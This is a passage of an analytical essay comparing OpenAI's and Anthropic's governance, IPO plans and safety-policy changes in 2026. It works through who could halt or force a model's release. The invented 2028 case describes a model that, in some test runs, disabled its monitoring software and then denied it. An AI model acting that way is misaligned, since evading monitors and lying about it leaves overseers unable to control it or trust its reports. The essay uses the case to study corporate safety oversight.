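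Weak investor demand is limited evidence of Altman's motive because he may not have known in early September how the private round would go. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI had reduced its targets for the round because investors showed less interest than expected. The June reports about the price are better evidence because they came first. The two motives also overlap, because a company that lists during a public scare about its product will probably get a lower price. A chief executive who cared only about money might therefore have chosen the same date and given the same reason.

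The postponement did little by itself to improve safety. OpenAI kept launching products, and on 10 September, the day before the interview, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks that runs on its GPT-6 Astra model. Staying private spares managers from quarterly reports while they work on safety, but OpenAI gave up the chance to raise far more than the $20 billion it is now seeking privately. Altman explained the decision on the company's behalf, and nobody has reported that the Foundation or its Safety and Security Committee asked for it.

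### Changes to the safety policies

In the same week that Amodei refused the Pentagon, Anthropic loosened its safety policy. Version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause development if the company could not be sure its models were safe. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic argued that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry. As the newsletter Memorandum explains the argument, safety commitments are hard to keep when they don't bind competitors, and a company that stops alone only changes who leads the race. Memorandum calls this logic coherent but notes that every participant in every arms race has used it.

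In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic writes that it remains "free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems", which allows a pause but does not require one. Dropping the earlier promise to pause is the only one of Anthropic's 2026 decisions that made its mission cheaper to pursue. If a model was ready before its safeguards were, the old promise would have forced Anthropic to stop or publicly break its word. Now it can go ahead and explain its reasons in a risk report.

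The timing looks suspicious because Anthropic had already hired lawyers to prepare for an IPO, and investors might have disliked a firm promise to stop. But Anthropic would have faced the competition it cited even if it had stayed private. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

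Under earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Trust. The trustees' views on version 3.0 are not public. The trustees have some influence over how Anthropic applies the policy because, according to thesythesis.ai, they can request an external review of the company's risk reports.

### Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone

After giving up its promise to pause by itself, Anthropic began to argue that the whole industry should slow down. In June, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. This came days after its confidential filing, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In a September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, joint control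 of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't specify what evidence would persuade it or who would decide.

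Anthropic gave investors a similar account of its position. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a warning in the S-1 that the regulation Anthropic supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". The S-1 presents this as a risk because the rules would apply to Anthropic too. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but thinks the other steps are no good unless the whole industry takes them. Investors could reasonably infer that Anthropic does not plan to slow down while its competitors keep going.

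Critics question whether Anthropic should have so much influence over the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing an IPO. Lansing thinks Anthropic wants to control regulation itself, and cites a Politico report that it was quietly promoting its own bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. The leading company has commercial reasons to favor an agreed slowdown, which might preserve its lead, and to avoid slowing down alone. The proposal could still be right, but these incentives are a good reason to let somebody else set the pace.

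Amodei also writes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates favor the company and competitors soon copy the practice. This is in tension with the rest of his argument, because competitors might then copy a voluntary delay too. Amodei could reply that embedded evaluators are much cheaper than a three-month delay, so competitors would use the delay to catch up instead of copying it. That is probably right, but it means Anthropic can lead by example mainly on precautions that cost little.

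Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the September proposal, which is easy when no one has to act first. Competition from China makes acting first harder. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that open Chinese models will probably answer whatever a user asks. She wondered whether American companies will then "start to rethink some of those guardrails".

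### An invented case: management wants to release the model

In this hypothetical case, set in 2028, both companies are listed and still have their current governance. One of them has finished a model that it expects to earn $5 billion a quarter, equal to nearly 30 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In a handful of several thousand test runs, the model switched off the software that was monitoring it and then denied it had done so. The safety team wants three months to find the cause. Management thinks extra monitoring would be enough and wants to release the model now.

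At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can stop the release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair receives the same information as the company's directors, so management would find it hard to hide the result from the committee. The directors can also refuse the release. They are not allowed to count the $5 billion as a loss to stockholders, though they might argue that the mission needs the money.

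If the committee orders a halt, neither management nor the shareholders can overrule it. The Foundation's full board probably could, by changing the committee's powers or its members. Nine of that board's eleven members are also directors of the company, so management might be able to win a majority. But the Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general before changing the committee's powers, and the attorney general could go to court.

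If the committee let the release go ahead, the Foundation could replace the company's directors. The attorneys general, if they found out in time, could sue to enforce the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. A stockholder with $2 million of shares could also sue, but minutes showing that the directors had seriously discussed the danger would be a strong defense.

At Anthropic, the power to halt the model belongs to a majority of the board, not to the Trust. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, so those four would have to agree with one another or persuade a director the founders chose. If one of the four seats were empty, as it was in October 2026, the board could split three to three. If the tie-breaking rule that loops found in the earlier charter still applied, the chief executive, who wanted to release the model, would have the deciding vote.

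The trustees might not hear about the test result unless they asked or management consulted them, as it did over Mythos. They could advise against the release and then replace up to three directors on their own, but replacing the fourth might require the employees' approval. Customers would probably have the model by then. A new board could still withdraw it, much as Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within days of launch, but this would not undo any harm already done.

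If Anthropic's board blocked the release, management would have no quick way around it. The founders have no vote on the directors the Trust elects. To weaken the Trust, they would apparently need support from employees and perhaps from a director the Trust had elected, and this could easily take longer than the three months of testing.

Stockholders could sue Anthropic's directors over either decision, as they could at OpenAI, but they would probably lose. No attorney general could intervene to protect Anthropic's mission. People harmed by the model could bring only ordinary claims against either company.

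Neither company would have to report the failed test to the SEC within four business days. California's SB 53 would require the company to summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk when it released the model. If either company told investors that the model had done well in safety tests and left out this failure, it could face a securities fraud suit. If the failure was important to investors, the company's next quarterly report could not present such behavior as only a possibility.

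### The same case: management wants to wait

Suppose instead that management wants to take the three months, and a group of large shareholders wants the model on sale immediately.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Can shareholders order the release? | No | No |
| Can they remove directors? | Yes, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in twelve months if the Foundation objects | Not against the founders' 50.1 percent for three seats, and they have no vote on the Trust's four |
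| Can they choose new directors? | No, the Foundation appoints them | Only if the founders agree or are deadlocked, and only for three seats |
| Can they sue over the lost sales? | Yes, with $2 million of stock, but the directors may consider only the mission | Yes, with $2 million of stock, but the law protects informed and disinterested directors |
| Who can overrule management? | The company's board, unless the safety committee has ordered a halt | A majority of the board |

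OpenAI's managers could protect themselves by asking the committee to order the halt. The shareholders would then have to complain to a charity whose directors they do not elect. Anthropic's managers could ask the trustees for public support, but the trustees' advice would not bind the board. The Trust's four directors must also consider stockholders' financial interests, so they could force the release if they thought the danger was trivial.

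If the company had never announced a launch date, it could probably keep the delay private until its next quarterly report. If it had announced a date, it would have to stop repeating that date, and it could not blame a chip shortage when the real cause was a failed test. Employees who knew about an important delay could not legally sell their shares until the public knew too.

The $5 billion in lost sales would equal only a third of 1 percent of a $1.5 trillion company's value. The share price might fall by much more than that, because investors would wonder whether the next model had the same fault. A 5 percent fall would reduce the company's value by $75 billion, 15 times the lost sales. Angry shareholders could sell their shares but could not force management to reverse its decision.

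Anthropic's suppliers might have more influence. If Google had not paid the last $10 billion of its promised funding by then, and the delay made Anthropic miss one of the revenue targets attached to it, Google might be able to withhold the money without winning a vote or a lawsuit.
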